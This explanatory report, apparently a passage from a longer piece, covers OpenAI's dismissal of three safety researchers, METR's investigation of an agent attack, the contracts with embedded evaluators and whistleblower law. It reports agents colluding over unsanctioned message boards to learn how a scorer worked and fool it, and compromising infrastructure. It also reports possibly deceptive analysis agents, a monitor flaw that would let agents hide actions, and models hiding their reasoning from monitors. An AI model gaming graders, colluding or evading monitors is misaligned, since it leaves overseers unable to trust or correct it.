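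OpenAI gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from the message board that the agents had set up, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their chain of thought (their written reasoning). The investigators also talked to nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data, but they couldn't search the company's systems themselves or run the internal model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI had barred its own researchers from using that model too.

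They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early reports had said they were trying to get the answers to their test.

Nobody could read that much material in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that some of the agents' analysis was deliberately misleading.

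OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well the company was handling its own investigation. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in his summary of the investigation, noted that agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May and that the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. METR could therefore tell the public what the agents did during the attack, but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them, which a regulator would most want to know.

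METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said that, apart from redactions it had marked, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. It also admitted that its investigators worried the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their findings, but any evaluator that depends on invitations has this problem, even with a good contract.

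A second project that summer had stricter limits on publication. METR and Redwood each placed one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine its monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. This time the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't checked the fixes.

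OpenAI staff disagreed about how much METR should see. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR.

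### The dismissals and the letter

Korbak worked on OpenAI's safety team, and Balesni and Wang worked on alignment. In 2025, before joining the company, Korbak and Balesni led a paper that argued for preserving the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought. Their co-authors came from several AI companies. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang coined the term "pacing", which the July open letter by AI company employees made famous.

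On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and its safety committees. They asked the company to do three things.

The first was to keep its most advanced models open to monitoring. If an agent writes in its chain of thought that it will try a stolen password, a monitoring system can read this and stop the agent before it acts. But a company can design a model that does more of its reasoning without writing it down. The monitor can then detect the login attempt but not the plan behind it. Such designs may make a model more capable, so if only one company avoids them, it could fall behind. That is why Balesni had been working on a joint commitment between companies.

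The researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to embed outside evaluators, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to back out. Finally, they asked the company to protect open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders, and to set clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

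OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. A research leader had told staff the same in a memo on 7 October, the day before the letter became public. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed support for such modest requests whether or not it was sincere.

The researchers and OpenAI agree on little about the dismissals. The researchers' account comes mainly from their letter, their posts on X and their comments to the Journal. OpenAI's comes from its spokespeople and a 9 October statement, which The Indian Express (2026) published in full.

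| Point in dispute | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | It told Korbak the problem was how he communicated with METR, Balesni that he spoke too much to outside safety groups, and Wang that she had accessed an executive's email | All three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information", more than once |
| Explanation given | They never received a written account of what they had mishandled | It found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter describes, but keeps employment matters private |
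| Contact with outsiders | It was part of their work, and they shared no confidential information | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| The executive's email | Wang had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported this at once | It had no problem with the access itself |
| Safety advocacy | Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests | The decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" |

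### The leak inquiry

The Journal later reported how the dismissals came about. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company was investigating a leak.

OpenAI's security staff called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set these messages to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

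Korbak and Balesni had work reasons to talk to Greenblatt. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak dealt with him on OpenAI's internal Slack as well as on Signal. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni helped write a similar proposal at OpenAI and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. METR has since employed him.

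OpenAI said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason it dismissed the researchers. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. The deleted messages don't prove a leak, since people delete messages for many reasons, but without a full record of what they wrote, the researchers can't use their messages to clear themselves either.

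### What remains unproven

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled or who received it. It has published no evidence that any of them gave secrets to Greenblatt or The Information. The researchers have produced no document or witness to show that OpenAI's leaders dismissed them for their views.

Their suspicion has some basis. They were among the company's most outspoken safety researchers, and two of them had led the argument for preserving monitoring just as OpenAI released a model that was harder to monitor. Wiblin thought OpenAI's stated reasons were probably a pretext because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though all three were dismissed at the same time. This is some evidence of a pretext, but three people can break different rules, and a single inquiry could easily end on the same day for all of them.

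OpenAI's best evidence that it was not trying to silence the researchers is that it could have acted earlier but tolerated their criticism. While still at the company, Balesni wrote publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI also had reason to investigate a news story about a closely guarded design, although Pachocki disputed the story's accuracy.

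A third explanation fits most of the known facts. OpenAI may have been looking for a leak and come to regard close contact with outside safety researchers as suspicious in itself. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as saying that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia" and lack of sleep. If so, OpenAI punished behaviour that outside evaluation needs, even though it didn't set out to punish safety advocacy.

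Although an employer can have good reasons to keep a dismissal private, OpenAI publicly accused the three researchers of a serious breach without saying what it was, which makes the accusation almost impossible for them to answer.

### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for taking security concerns to the board.

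By mid-May, eight people known for their concerns about AI safety had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company. OpenAI's agreements had required employees to stay silent and let the company revoke stock options it had already granted. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI removed these clauses in May.

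In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. The second request is closest to the 2026 dispute, because Korbak and Balesni say they got into trouble for talking to independent experts, not for going public.

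### What the law protects

Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI discovers that a model has been switching off its monitoring during internal use, and she believes it could carry out a devastating cyber attack without anyone noticing. The law treats a report to California's attorney general very differently from a Signal message that describes the problem to a METR researcher and asks how to test for it.

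California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) protects the report to the attorney general if the researcher's job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. She must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, though her belief can turn out to be wrong. A catastrophic risk, as in Anthropic's draft bill, means one of more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage.

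If OpenAI then dismissed her, she would have to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Federal trade-secrets law also protects her if she discloses a secret to an official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

This protection does not cover her conversation with METR. SB 53 covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. A private evaluator is none of these, even if its staff work in the same building. If OpenAI had authorised the conversation, she could point to that permission, but she might later have to argue about how far it extended. Korbak and Balesni describe being in roughly this position.

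SB 53 might protect some of what the three did inside the company. The act covers reports to managers, and Korbak and Balesni both raised concerns internally. They would need to show that they warned of a specific catastrophic danger, which is harder than showing that they opposed a type of design because it makes models harder to monitor. They would also need to show that the warnings contributed to their dismissal.

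The EU Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former staff who reasonably believe that what they report is true, and it covers reports to EU bodies such as the AI Office. If a worker shows that she made a report and was then treated badly, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for the treatment. An OpenAI employee in Dublin could rely on these rules, but one in San Francisco probably couldn't, because the directive operates through the national laws of EU countries.

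The directive doesn't generally protect technical discussions with a private evaluator either. But it lets a company appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel. If OpenAI gave METR that job, OpenAI's European staff could report breaches of the Act to METR with legal protection.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect more people than SB 53. As introduced, it covers employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers about violations of federal law, or about a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It has no 50-casualty threshold, so the researcher's report would qualify more easily. But it doesn't list private evaluators among those who can receive a protected report.

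Legislators wrote these protections for people who report wrongdoing to someone with authority over the company. But much of an evaluator's work relies on ordinary technical conversations, in which an engineer explains how a system works or mentions a problem that may turn out to be trivial. Whether staff can safely have those conversations therefore depends on the company's own rules and its contract with the evaluator.

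### Reactions, and the contracts with evaluators

Korbak told the Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and frightened employees would be unlikely to confirm it publicly. Mowshowitz observed that current staff had made no comment. Former employees were less cautious, and one of them, Girish Sastry, wrote that OpenAI gives vague explanations and expects people to forget the story.

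On 9 September, before the dismissals, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman asking why OpenAI had given METR and Redwood data from only a limited period, and whether it had refused them anything. He also asked whether the company had rejected any recommendations from its board's Safety and Security Committee. He cited a post by Korbak, among other sources, on Astra being harder to monitor. OpenAI dismissed Korbak three weeks later, but denies that speaking out played any part in the dismissal.

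In mid-November, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The case could bring more of OpenAI's internal safety records into court.

OpenAI signed its contracts with METR and the three other embedded evaluators on 16 November. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to cut ties with METR, but it didn't. One of METR's two assessments is a search for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and METR can choose what to investigate in it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). This gives METR more freedom than the seven fixed questions did in the summer.

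The rules on talking to employees are much tighter. Apollo Research, one of the other three, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. The six can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

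Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that her team has been ignoring monitoring alerts. If she isn't on the approved list, Apollo won't hear the details until OpenAI knows she wants to talk. If she is on the list, Apollo can listen, but it can't publish what she says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

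These terms partly meet the request for clear rules, since the approved contacts know they may talk to Apollo. But they do little for an employee who fears her managers. Wang has said she worries that staff will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She and Mowshowitz think the contracts fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

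Anthropic chose a more permissive rule in October, when it agreed to give METR employee-like access. It said its employees should share information with METR except in certain categories it considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. Under that rule, an employee doesn't need to be on a list to talk to METR. However, the exception covers the internal design of models, which was the subject of OpenAI's leak inquiry.
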